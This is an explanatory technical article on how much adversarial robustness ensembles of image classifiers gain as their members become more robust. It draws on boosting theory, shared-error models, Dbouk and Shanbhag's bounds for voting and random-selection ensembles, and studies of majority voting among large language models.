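# Why ensembles add less robustness as their member classifiers become more robust

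## Robust classifiers, ensembles and the weak-learner analogy

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "ship" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, its members, into a single answer. This usually helps, because members that make different mistakes can outvote each other's errors. Neural networks, the usual image classifiers, often fail on inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause errors. A classifier is robust to the extent that it still gives the right answer on such inputs. Researchers have tried ensembles as a defence against these attacks. If one robust classifier is right on half of all attacked inputs, how often would an ensemble of three be right?

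*Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) reports that a single network trained to withstand attack resisted it on 44% of test images, while two such networks, trained separately and then combined, resisted it on 47%. Single networks have improved since then, but small gains like this one need explaining.

### What counts as resisting an attack

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, one of which is frogs. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Under the usual rules, an attacker may change all of these numbers, each by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Papers write this limit as 8/255. A classifier is robust on a picture of a frog only if it answers "frog" under every perturbation, or pattern of changes,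 within the limit. A single perturbation that changes the answer counts as a failure, however hard it was to find.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which a classifier resists in this sense. Adversarial risk is one minus that share. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a definition that also covers classifiers with a random element:

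$$\eta(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbb{E}_f\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x+\delta) \neq y\}\right]\right]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is its true class and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The innermost part is the chance that the classifier $f$ errs on the perturbed input. The attacker picks the perturbation $\delta$ from $S$ that maximizes this chance, and the outer average is over inputs. If $S$ contains only the zero perturbation, the formula gives the ordinary error rate.

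Nobody can try every perturbation of 3,072 numbers, so in practice robust accuracy means accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has tried. A few methods, such as randomized smoothing, use a proof instead of a test. The standard test is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the whole classifier, including its weights. For an ensemble, the attacker knows every member and the rule for combining them. A common version, projected gradient descent, changes the image in small steps. At each step, it finds the direction of change in each pixel value that would increase the classifier's loss, moves all the values slightly in those directions, and pulls back any that have left the allowed range.

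Grefenstette and colleagues also tested undefended networks. Under a 20-step attack, a pair of them seemed to resist on 38% of images, against 9% for a single network. After 500 steps, the pair was down to 2% and the single network to 4%, so the pair's apparent gain came entirely from stopping the attack too early.

Adversarial training is the main way to make a network robust. Each training step perturbs images to attack the current network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on both the clean and the perturbed images. In experiments by Grefenstette and colleagues, this raised a single network's robust accuracy from 4% to 44% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 95% to 84%.

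How much robustness an ensemble can add depends on transfer, where a perturbation made to fool one classifier also fools another. Suppose three members each resist on half of all inputs, and the ensemble goes with the majority. If no single perturbation ever fools two members at once, the ensemble resists on every input. If every perturbation that fools one member fools all three, the ensemble resists on only 50%, the same as each member. The ensemble can also do worse than its members. If 75% of inputs each have a perturbation that fools exactly two of the three, the majority fails on all of those inputs. With the same member scores, the ensemble can therefore resist on anywhere from 25% to 100% of inputs, depending on the number of shared failures, which are inputs where a single perturbation fools enough members to fool the ensemble. Dbouk and Shanbhag, who work out the two-member case,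 want many inputs where an attacker can fool either member but never both with one perturbation. They note that transfer makes such inputs hard to get in practice.

### Three ways to combine members

Classifiers normally produce a score for each class and answer with the highest. Say the attacker has perturbed the frog picture, and three members now give these scores:

| | Frog | Cat | Member's own answer |
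|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.90 | 0.10 | frog |
| Member B | 0.40 | 0.60 | cat |
| Member C | 0.45 | 0.55 | cat |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.42 | |

Score averaging takes the mean of each column and predicts "frog", because A is confident and the other two are nearly undecided. Majority vote ignores confidence and wrongly predicts "cat" by two votes to one. Random selection draws one member for each query and returns its prediction, which is "frog" with probability 1/3. For this perturbation, the expected errors are 0, 1 and 2/3, respectively.

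With more than two classes, averaging scores can return a class that no member ranked first, if every member ranked it a close second. An attack can therefore fool every member without fooling the ensemble.

On ordinary data, the choice between averaging and voting may hardly matter. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, computed both in all his classification experiments and found "virtually identical" error rates. An attacker, though, can search for inputs on which the two rules disagree. Random selection runs one member per query instead of all of them, so it uses no more computation than a single classifier. It offers protection because the attacker must choose a perturbation before the draw, though they may know the members and the odds of drawing each one.

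### Where the expectation of a large gain comes from

*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) traces ensembling back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each juror is right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of the others, then a larger jury's majority is more likely to be right. Three jurors who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time. With eleven jurors the figure is 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. The theorem's premises, as listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, include competence, independence and a choice between two options. Jurors who are right exactly half the time gain nothing from voting, however many of them there are, which is a problem for an ensemble that starts with three classifiers at 50%.

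Machine learning took up the idea with a harder version of the problem. A weak learner is an algorithm whose prediction rules beat random guessing only slightly, but do so on any mix of examples. Can one build an accurate classifier out of such rules? Running the algorithm many times and taking a vote is the obvious plan, and the computer scientist Michael Kearns had argued in 1988 that it does not work. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that a more careful procedure does. His method trains three rules:

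- The original examples supply the training data for rule 1.
- Rule 2 trains on a filtered mix in which rule 1 is right only about half the time, so that repeating rule 1 would be useless.
- Rule 3 trains only on examples where the other two disagree.

A majority vote of the three then has error at most $3a^2 - 2a^3$, where $a$ is the guaranteed maximum error of each rule on its own training mix. This bound is less than $a$ when $0 < a < 1/2$, and applying the construction recursively makes the error arbitrarily small. Methods of this kind are called boosting. Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, simplified the construction to one large vote and showed that it uses the smallest possible number of rules.

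Freund's doctoral thesis, *Data filtering and distribution modeling algorithms for machine learning* (1993), explains why the filtering is necessary. Weak rules that err independently are easy to boost, because the error of their combined vote falls rapidly as rules are added. But without filtering, a weak learner may produce the same rule every time, and a vote among identical rules is no more accurate than one of them alone. The remedy is to keep shifting the training mix toward examples that earlier rules got wrong. Done properly, this takes no more rules than if their errors were independent. The theorem applies to weak learners that are deliberately made to differ in this way.

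Breiman's bagging makes members differ less deliberately, by training each on its own random resample of the training data, drawn with replacement. The members then vote. For decision trees, which change a lot when the data change a little, bagging reduced error by 6% to 77% across eleven data sets. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by the most similar training example, Breiman found no change on six data sets. Each resample includes a given training example with probability 0.632, so most members find the same nearest neighbour and give the same answer. He warned that bagging can slightly harm a stable method. On a diabetes data set, bagging reduced the error only from 25.3% to 23.9%, and he conjectured that little further improvement was possible there, since the best of 22 other methods had an error of 22.3%.

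Whether an ensemble helps weak classifiers more than strong ones depends on how it is built. In *Experiments with a New Boosting Algorithm*, Freund and Schapire (1996) tested boosting and bagging on 27 benchmark problems, using member classifiers of different strengths. The weakest were rules that test a single attribute of the input, and the strongest were trees built by a program called C4.5. Boosting cut the error of the single-attribute rules by 55.2% on average and that of the trees by 24.8%. Bagging helped the trees more, cutting their error by 20.0% and that of the simple rules by at most 11.0%. Weak classifiers can also be stable, and bagging improves stable classifiers little.

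The weak-learner analogy supports a reasonable guess about robustness, but only a shaky inference. It treats a classifier that resists attack on half of all inputs as a sort of weak learner, so combining several should produce a strong one, with less left to gain as the members get stronger. But two networks that go through the same adversarial training on the same images, differing only in their random starting weights, are more like the plain reruns that Kearns had dismissed than like Schapire's three rules. Boosting methods designed for robustness try to supply the missing difference between members. The analogy also fails for the least robust classifiers. Under a strong attack, an undefended network is right on about 4% of CIFAR-10 images, which is too low for a weak learner because blind guessing among ten classes would get 10%. Pairing two such networks gained nothing.

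### Two readings of the claim

The claim being tested is that an ensemble adds less robustness as its members become more robust. "Less" can refer to the absolute gain or the relative gain. The absolute gain is the members' average adversarial risk minus the ensemble's, in percentage points. The relative gain is that difference divided by the members' average risk, which is the fraction of the members' failures that the ensemble removes. In the experiment where robust accuracy rose from 44% to 47%, adversarial risk fell from 56% to 53%, so the absolute gain was 3 points and the relative gain was about 5%.

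Suppose better training now halves the members' risk to 28%, and an ensemble of them gets to 26.5%. The absolute gain has dropped from 3 points to 1.5, but the relative gain is still about 5%. The claim is therefore true of the absolute gain, but only because there is less risk left to remove. The ensemble still removes the same share of it. Theisen and colleagues point out that, for ordinary error rates, the absolute difference tends to be small whenever the average error is small, which makes it a poor basis for comparing tasks of different difficulty. They use the relative measure instead.

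The relative reading is the stronger claim. If the relative gain falls as members become more robust, the absolute gain must fall too, because it is the relative gain multiplied by the members' risk, which is also falling. But the absolute gain can fall while the relative gain stays the same, as the halving example shows. Shrinking percentage-point gains are therefore not evidence for the relative reading until they are divided by the members' risk. A fair comparison also needs members of different robustness that were tested against the same attack under the same limit.

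Nor does classical theory lend the relative reading any support. Schapire's bound happens to equal the error of three independent jurors, and it gives these figures:

| Error of each rule | Error of the vote, at most | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 4.8 points | 12% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 7.2 points | 72% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.97 points | 97% |

As independent classifiers improve, the absolute gain from combining them rises and then falls, while the relative gain keeps rising. A majority vote of three independent classifiers that are each nearly always right removes almost all of the error that one of them would make alone. If ensembles of robust classifiers instead remove a smaller fraction of failures as their members improve, a lack of remaining errors cannot be the reason. The more likely cause is that more robust members fail on the same inputs more often.

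## Predicting what a vote gains from its members' errors

We ignore the attacker for now. If someone with one classifier trains two more like it, the gain from a vote among the three depends, as it does with attacks, on how often they fail on the same inputs. The simplest assumption is that they err independently.

### Three members that err independently

Suppose each of three members misclassifies a share $e$ of inputs, and that one member's error on an input gives no information about the other two. With two classes, a majority vote is wrong when at least two members are wrong. A given pair errs while the third member is right with probability $e^2(1-e)$, and there are three such pairs. All three err with probability $e^3$. The vote's error therefore has the same form as Schapire's bound:

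$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3$$

Subtracting this from $e$ gives the absolute gain, $e(1-e)(1-2e)$. Dividing by $e$ gives the relative gain, $(1-e)(1-2e)$.

| Error of each member | Error of the vote | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 2.5 points | 5.5% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 9.6 points | 48% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 4.3 points | 86% |

The absolute gain peaks at 9.6 points, when each member is wrong about 21% of the time. If members are wrong more than 50% of the time, the factor $1-2e$ is negative and voting increases the error. The relative gain has no peak, as the figures for Schapire's bound showed.

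With more than two classes, the formula gives an upper limit on the vote's error, because two wrong members outvote the right one only if they pick the same wrong class.

### Inputs that defeat every member

Now let there be a share $s$ of inputs on which all three members fail, while on the rest they err independently with probability $u$. Each member's error is $s + (1-s)u$. The vote fails on all of the shared inputs and on a fraction $3u^2 - 2u^3$ of the others, which makes the absolute gain $(1-s)\,u(1-u)(1-2u)$. Holding $s$ at 20% and letting the members improve everywhere else gives:

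| $u$ | Error of each member | Error of the vote | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 44% | 37.3% | 6.7 points | 15% |
| 0.10 | 28% | 22.2% | 5.8 points | 21% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 20.6% | 3.4 points | 14% |
| 0.01 | 20.8% | 20.0% | 0.8 points | 4% |

In the last row the vote removes 4% of the members' errors, whereas it would remove 46% if members with the same 20.8% error rate erred independently. Shared errors have sharply reduced the relative gain, and adding members would not restore it, because the vote's error can't go below $s$ however many members there are.

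Let $\varphi$ be the fraction of a member's errors that fall on the shared inputs. The relative gain is then exactly $(1-\varphi)(1-u)(1-2u)$. As $u$ approaches zero, the last two factors approach 1, so the relative gain approaches $1-\varphi$, the fraction of errors that are the member's own. In the table, $\varphi$ rises from 45% to 96% because training reduced only the separate errors. If training had cut both $s$ and $u$ tenfold, from $s=0.2$ and $u=0.1$ to $s=0.02$ and $u=0.01$, the relative gain would have risen from 21% to 32%. The relative gain collapses only when the shared errors shrink more slowly than the separate ones.

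Correlation between the members' errors is not enough to produce it. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a smoother kind of sharing, in which each input has a difficulty common to all members, each member adds random noise of its own, and an error occurs when the total crosses a threshold. A very large vote is then wrong on exactly those inputs that each member gets wrong more than half the time. If the members' underlying scores have correlation $\rho$, the vote's error tends to

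$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is a floor above zero, like $s$. But take $\rho = 0.5$: members with 20% error get down to 11.7%, a relative gain of about 40%, while members with 5% error get down to 1%, a relative gain of 80%. With the correlation fixed, better members still gain relatively more.

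Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared the two pictures on 67 large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 test, or 5.2%. The smooth model, fitted to the measured correlation of 0.78, predicts 2.1%. There seems to be a hard core of problems that defeat every model, though 17 is a small number to estimate its size from (the 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%). Its size also depends on the question format. On 79 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong, but with the options removed, every model got ten of the same questions wrong. When there are four options, at least one model in a large pool is almost certain to guess correctly.

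### What disagreement reveals

Nobody gets to see $s$ and $u$ directly. What one can do is run the members on labelled test inputs and count. For three members, an old counting identity holds whatever the dependence between their errors, and Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses it to study votes among language models. Let $D$ be the share of inputs on which a pair of members both fail, averaged over the three pairs, and $F$ the share on which all three fail. An input that defeats exactly two members counts in one pair, and an input that defeats all three counts in three pairs, so

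$$\text{vote error} = 3D - 2F$$

Independence gives $D=e^2$ and $F=e^3$, which is the earlier formula.

The identity also shows that pairwise figures alone can't determine the vote's error. Suppose three members each err on 20% of inputs, and every pair fails together on 10%. If all pairs fail together on the same inputs, $F$ is 10% and the vote's error is 10%, half that of a member. If no input makes all three fail, $F$ is zero and the vote's error is 30%, 1.5 times that of a member. Chen proves that, for three or more members, two ensembles can match in every member's error rate and every pairwise correlation and still differ in how often all members fail.

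Theisen and colleagues exclude the bad case with a condition they call competence. Let $W$ be the fraction of members that are wrong on a given input. An ensemble is competent if, for every $t$ from 0 to 1/2,

$$P\left(W \in [t, \tfrac12)\right) \ \ge\ P\left(W \in [\tfrac12, 1-t]\right)$$

The condition requires narrow wins for the right answer to be at least as common as equally narrow losses. The 30% example violates it because whenever any members are wrong, they outnumber the right ones two to one. Without the condition, a vote's error can come close to twice its members' average. For example, if 49 of 100 members are always right and the other 51 are all wrong on the same tenth of inputs, the average error is 5.1% and the vote's error is 10%.

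Theisen and colleagues proved that a competent ensemble never does worse than its average member. Their ensembles met the competence condition in nearly all tests. The exceptions were on two small language data sets, where the violations were slight and could be noise.

How much a competent ensemble gains depends on disagreement. The ensemble improvement rate (EIR) is their name for the relative gain of a majority vote. The disagreement-error ratio (DER) is the share of inputs on which two randomly drawn members give different answers, divided by the members' average error. It lies between 0 and 2, because two members can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. For $K$ classes, the theorem is

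$$\text{DER} \ \ge\ \text{EIR}\ \ge\ \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\text{DER} - \frac{3K-4}{K}$$

The left half follows from how often members differ from the vote. A vote can correct a member only on inputs where the two differ. Because the vote is the most popular answer, a member differs from it no more often, on average, than from another randomly drawn member. The vote therefore can't lower the members' average error rate by more than the average rate at which two members disagree.

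For the right half, competence implies that the vote's error is at most twice the rate at which two random members are both wrong. With two classes, two members disagree exactly when only one of them is wrong, so the both-wrong rate is the average error minus half the disagreement rate. Together, these give EIR ≥ DER − 1.

When the ratio is below 1, the upper bound is the useful one. At a ratio of 0.3, a vote can remove at most 30% of the errors, however many members it has. Above 1, the upper bound is uninformative, since no vote can remove more than all the errors, and the lower bound becomes the useful one. With two classes and a ratio of 1.4, the vote must remove at least 40% of the errors. With ten classes, the lower bound is 1.8 DER − 2.6, which is positive only above a ratio of about 1.44. For a ten-class ensemble with a ratio between 1 and 1.44, the theory guarantees only that voting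 won't hurt.

The bounds can be tight or very loose. In the last row of the shared-error table, assuming two classes, the ratio is 0.05, so the relative gain is at most 5%, and the actual gain is 4%. For three independent members with 5% error, the ratio is 1.27, which guarantees a relative gain of at least 27%, but the actual gain is 86%.

Someone with three trained members in hand can do better than a bound. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, start from the fact that two random draws from $N$ members pick the same member twice with probability $1/N$, and a member never disagrees with itself. Average disagreement among $N$ members is therefore about $1 - 1/N$ times its value for a very large ensemble, and three members display two-thirds of it. For two classes, their forecast for a vote of $N$ members comes to

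$$\frac{4}{3}\left[e - \frac{3(N-1)}{4N}\,D_3\right]$$

where $D_3$ is the disagreement measured on the first three. If the average error is 10% and $D_3$ is 6%, the forecast is 9.3% for three members, 7.9% for ten and 7.3% for an unlimited number. The factor 4/3 is an empirical regularity. Theory allows it to be as high as 2 for competent ensembles, but for neural networks with no errors on their training data it stayed below 4/3 in all but one of the cases they measured. The forecasts, which include an extra term when there are more than two classes, came very close to the actual error of votes among image classifiers on five data sets.

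### Trees gain more than networks that fit their training data

Theisen and colleagues measured the members' disagreement relative to their error, and the gain from voting, in eight combinations of model and data set, varying the size of the models. The relationship between the two was close to a straight line, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six combinations and about 0.8 in the other two, both on a data set about thyroid disease. The slope differed between model types even on the same data, which the theory does not explain.

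The most important factor was whether the members interpolate, meaning that they make no errors on their own training data. One set of experiments used bagged classifiers built on randomly generated features, which can be made larger by adding features. The ratio and the relative gain both rose with size until the members could just fit their training data, and then fell, with the largest classifiers having ratios below 1. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, showed the same rise but then stayed level. A tree stops growing once it has sorted its training examples perfectly, so it can't grow into the range where disagreement between networks falls.

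Ordinary neural networks behaved like the random-feature classifiers. In CIFAR-10 experiments with ensembles of five networks, at many widths and training settings, every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of interpolating networks. The same held for 25 copies of BERT, a language network, each trained from its own random start and then adapted to seven language tasks with fairly little data, with a ratio below 1 on every task. But networks drawn by a Bayesian method, which samples many plausible networks instead of optimizing each one to fit, do not interpolate, and their ensembles had ratios above 1 and large relative gains on both data sets tried.

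This is decent evidence that the relative gain can fall as members become more powerful. Because the gain is measured on a relative scale, the fall isn't just due to fewer errors being left. But the experiments compare members that interpolate their training data with members that don't, rather than accurate members with inaccurate ones. A bigger network usually interpolates more easily and classifies better, and the experiments do not separate the two.

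### Votes among large language models

Large language models provide a newer test, with much stronger ensemble members. People take a vote either by sampling several answers from one model and choosing the most common, or by polling different models.

Gains measured in percentage points can be misleading. Loo (2025) argues in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* that repeated sampling has become wasteful for strong models. In one example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 when a second model picked the most consistent of 15 answers. Gaining only 1.6 points for about 15 times the computation makes the complaint fair. But the error rate also fell from 2% to 0.4%, an 80% reduction, though on a few hundred problems this is only a handful of answers. A smaller Gemini model gained 0.4 points on a test of questions that combine facts from several documents.

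Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports the same problem with comparing raw gains. The study compares models that write out their reasoning before answering with models that don't, including two that can do either with identical weights. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples added 1.1 points for the reasoning models, which were stronger, and 3.5 for the others, but the gains were nearly equal when divided by the errors available to correct (0.250 and 0.249). On four other benchmarks, the stronger models had the larger relative gain, 16% against 9%.

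Shared errors did get worse in one sense. In all ten comparisons, switching reasoning on with the same weights made two wrong answers to a problem more likely to coincide. For the larger model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. In the shared-error model, this means the hard core shrank along with the rest, so the relative gain did not fall, even though the members became much stronger and the absolute gain fell threefold.

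The gain from voting also changes sign at 50% accuracy when the votes are repeated samples from one model. The samples are independent given the question, so voting pushes the result toward the model's most likely answer, whether right or wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of 198 hard science questions for one small model and on 65.7% for another.

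Models from different companies and training runs often make the same errors, which can reduce the benefit of polling them together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for shared developers, architecture and size. A vote's gain depends on both how often models are wrong together and how often they then choose the same wrong answer, and these percentages measure only the second.

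The comparisons so far use a vote's average member as the baseline. Because models differ in quality, someone choosing between a vote and a single model would compare the vote with its best member, which is much harder to beat. Kim formed all 4,060 trios from 30 models on a broad multiple-choice test, and the vote beat the best member in 9.95% of them. On two other benchmarks the figures were 4.68% and 0.61%. Cases where the best model was right but the other two outvoted it were about three to four times as common as cases where it was wrong and the other two corrected it. In Chen's 455 trios, the vote scored on average 10 points below its best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one.

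In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all of them failed on only 1.6%. Most of the vote's errors were on questions that a minority got right, and models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The simple model, in which every member fails on a share $s$ of inputs, therefore understates the problem, because a vote fails whenever a majority gives the same wrong answer.

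Ensembles whose members are of similar quality do better. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared trios of different models with three samples from the best one. The mixed trios were more accurate by 2.7 points on average, and by at least 1 point in each of 60 ways of splitting the data. The different models' errors had a correlation of 0.42, against 0.80 between samples of the same model. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more alike (0.59), the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports gains of a similar size from choosing members for diversity. The diverse ensembles gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable ones on all ten benchmarks, with 9.0 per hundred against 9.9 on the multiple-choice test that Kim also used.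 On the hardest benchmark, wrong answers fell by 4.3 per hundred, but partly because the vote more often produced no answer, which also reduced right answers by 1.2 per hundred.

Ensembles of language models have helped most clearly when training data is limited. Computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, so developers may soon have more of it than one model can use well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates how low the prediction error on new text could go with unlimited computation and a fixed amount of text, and finds that combining independently trained models reaches a markedly lower limit than enlarging a single one. Compressing the ensemble into a single model an eighth of its size kept 83% of the benefit. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) also report steady improvement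 as they use more computation on ensembles trained on 100 million tokens (word fragments). Both studies measure the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so their gains do not translate directly into the error of a vote. They do show that when a single model has stopped benefiting from greater size, its remaining errors can still include a part that independently trained copies do not share.

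## Allowing for an attacker who picks the input

The formulas for ordinary errors assume that all members receive the same input. They still do when an attacker targets the ensemble, but each member's own adversarial risk is measured by attacking that member separately. The attacker may fool member A with one perturbation of a picture and member B with another, but defeating the ensemble requires a single perturbation that makes members fail together.

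So for each input, take all the allowed perturbations and mark which of them fool A, which fool B and which fool C. Dbouk and Shanbhag draw these sets as shaded regions inside a disc. Member A resists on this input only if its region is empty. A majority vote of three fails only where two regions overlap, because a perturbation that lies in just one region leaves two correct votes. (With more than two classes, the vote can survive even an overlap, if the two wrong members pick different classes and the tie-break goes the right way.)

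Suppose that every input has only three harmful perturbations, one that fools only A, one that fools only B and one that fools only C. Each member then has an adversarial risk of 1, but the vote has a risk of 0. This couldn't happen with ordinary errors, because members that are always wrong can't form a correct majority. At the opposite extreme, the same perturbations fool all three members on every input, and the gain from voting is zero.

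### How much worse than its members a vote can be

If the vote fails on an input, some perturbation fools at least two members, so at least two of the three regions are non-empty. That input therefore adds at least 2 to the members' combined count of failures. Averaging over inputs, with $R$ for the vote's adversarial risk and $\eta_1, \eta_2, \eta_3$ for the members', gives

$$R \ \le\ \frac{\eta_1+\eta_2+\eta_3}{2}$$

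Three members that each have a risk of 50% can thus form a vote with a risk of at most 75%. The earlier example of an ensemble doing worse than its members reaches this limit. For a larger odd number $M$ of members with equal risk, the same count gives a limit of $2M/(M+1)$ times their risk, which approaches double as $M$ grows.

Attacks on pairs of members give a tighter upper limit on the vote's error. Let $D$ be the share of inputs on which one perturbation fools both members of a pair, averaged over the three pairs, and $F$ the share on which one perturbation fools all three members. For ordinary errors, the vote's error equals $3D - 2F$. Under attack, this is only an upper limit, because an input may have one perturbation that fools A and B and another that fools B and C, but none that fools A and C. That input counts twice in $3D$, although the vote fails on it only once. The limit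 also depends on the strength of the attacks, because a weak attack misses overlaps and makes $D$ look too small.

Score averaging has a weaker guarantee, because one member's large score can outweigh the others. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two classifiers that score points in the plane, where a positive score means class 1. One adds the two coordinates, and the other subtracts the second from the first. The points (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) are equally common and both belong to class 1. The first classifier scores them 1 and −3, and the second scores them −3 and 1. Perturbations shorter than about 0.7 can't change any of these signs, so each classifier has a risk of 50%. The average score is −1 on both points, so the ensemble has a risk of 100%, even without an attack. In general, averaging can fail wherever a single member fails, and its risk can be as high as the sum of the members'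 risks.

### Drawing one of two members at random

Random selection behaves differently because the attacker has to commit to a perturbation before the draw. With two members, some inputs have a harmful perturbation for each member but none that fools both. Let $P$ be the share of such inputs. There the attacker must bet on one member, and if the draw has even odds the bet fails half the time. On all other inputs, the attacker does as well against the draw as against the two members separately, on average. The risk of the even draw is therefore

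$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$$

This is lower than the better member's risk exactly when $P > |\eta_1-\eta_2|$. If the risks are 50% and 60% and $P$ is 20%, the draw has a risk of 45%. If the second member's risk is 75%, the draw has a risk of 52.5%, so the first member does better alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag also prove that uneven odds never beat both an even draw and the better member alone, so the defender only needs to compare those two.

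Suppose two equal members each have a risk of 0.5 and $P = 0.2$. The draw then has a risk of 0.40. If better training lowers the members' risk to 0.3 and $P$ to 0.06, the draw's risk falls to 0.27. The absolute gain drops from 10 points to 3, and the relative gain from 20% to 10%. For two equal members with risk $\eta$, the relative gain is $P/(2\eta)$, so it halved because $P$ fell from 40% of the members' risk to 20%. If $P$ had fallen only to 0.12, in proportion to the risk, the draw's risk would have been 0.24 and the relative gain would have stayed at 20%. Random selection between two equal members therefore gives a smaller relative gain as they improve only if $P$ falls proportionally faster than their risk.

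### A floor for larger random ensembles

For any number of members, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove a floor that no choice of odds can get under. Sort the members' risks upwards, so that $\eta_1$ is the smallest. The risk of random selection is then at least

$$\min_k \frac{\eta_k}{k}$$

The floor is the risk in the best case, where no perturbation fools two members at once and every input on which a stronger member can be fooled is also one on which each weaker member can be fooled. If the ensemble then picks one of its $k$ strongest members at random, with equal probability, the attacker has a one-in-$k$ chance of success on a share $\eta_k$ of inputs, so the risk is $\eta_k/k$. For members with risks of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, this gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 for $k = 1$, 2 and 3, so the floor is 0.2, from choosing between the two strongest members.

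If all $M$ members have the same risk $\eta$, the floor is $\eta/M$, and the largest possible absolute gain is $(1-1/M)\eta$, which is proportional to their risk. Five members with a risk of 0.5 could gain at most 40 points, and five with a risk of 0.3 at most 24. The largest relative gain is 80% in both cases. The same holds for the other ways of combining members. For three equal members, as long as no entry exceeds 1, the possible risks are:

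| Rule | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection, even odds | $\eta/3$ | $\eta$ |
| Majority vote | 0 | $1.5\,\eta$ |
| Score averaging | 0 | $3\,\eta$ |

Every entry scales with $\eta$, so the members' risk limits the gain in percentage points. The relative gain can still rise or fall, depending on the overlaps.

The floor does leave weaker classifiers more room to improve in one situation, where a single robust member is combined with helpers that have no robustness. With $M$ members in total, the floor is then the smaller of $\eta_1$ and $1/M$. A robust member with a risk of 0.56 might gain from one helper, but a member with a risk of 0.3 needs at least three. With three helpers, the mix can remove at most 55% of the risk for the weaker member and 17% for the stronger one.

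Members with similar weaknesses should also split the probability that a single member would get. Suppose that on half the inputs, one perturbation fools A and another fools both B and C. On the other half, no perturbation fools A, and the attacker can fool B or C but not both at once. Drawing each member a third of the time gives a risk of 0.5, no better than using A alone. Drawing A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each gives 0.375. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that for three members, the best odds are always among ten settings, including this one.

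The measured risk of real ensembles is far above the floor. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained five small networks from different random starts, then attacked both the individual networks and an ensemble that picks one of them at random with equal probability. On CIFAR-10, the networks' average risk was 57.9% and the floor was 11.6%. The ensemble's risk was 54.2%, a relative gain of 6.4%. Ensembles of two other network designs, both more robust, had relative gains of 6.0% and 5.5%, though the last had only four members. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the order was reversed, with the least robust design gaining 2.2% and the other two about 3.2%. Six ensembles are too few to settle whether the relative gain shrinks as members become more robust, but they show that the attacker rarely has to choose between members.

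### Whether randomness itself helps

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the defender may choose any classifiers, a random mix of two can beat any deterministic classifier against a certain kind of attacker. The paper treats the problem as a game in which the attacker's score is the share of errors minus a penalty for each input moved. The penalty is a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 in one version of the game, and grows with the distance moved in another.

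Their construction starts from any deterministic classifier and the best attack on it. Because the attacker faces a penalty, this attack moves only the inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. A second classifier is chosen as the best response to that attack. The defender uses the original classifier with probability $\alpha$ and the second otherwise, where $\alpha$ is less than 1 but greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The attacker's best score against this mix is strictly lower than against the original classifier.

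In a small illustration by Pinot and colleagues, the attacker can flip 8 points, adversarial training reduces this to 7, and an even mix reduces the expected number to 6.5. The theorem gives no minimum size for the improvement.

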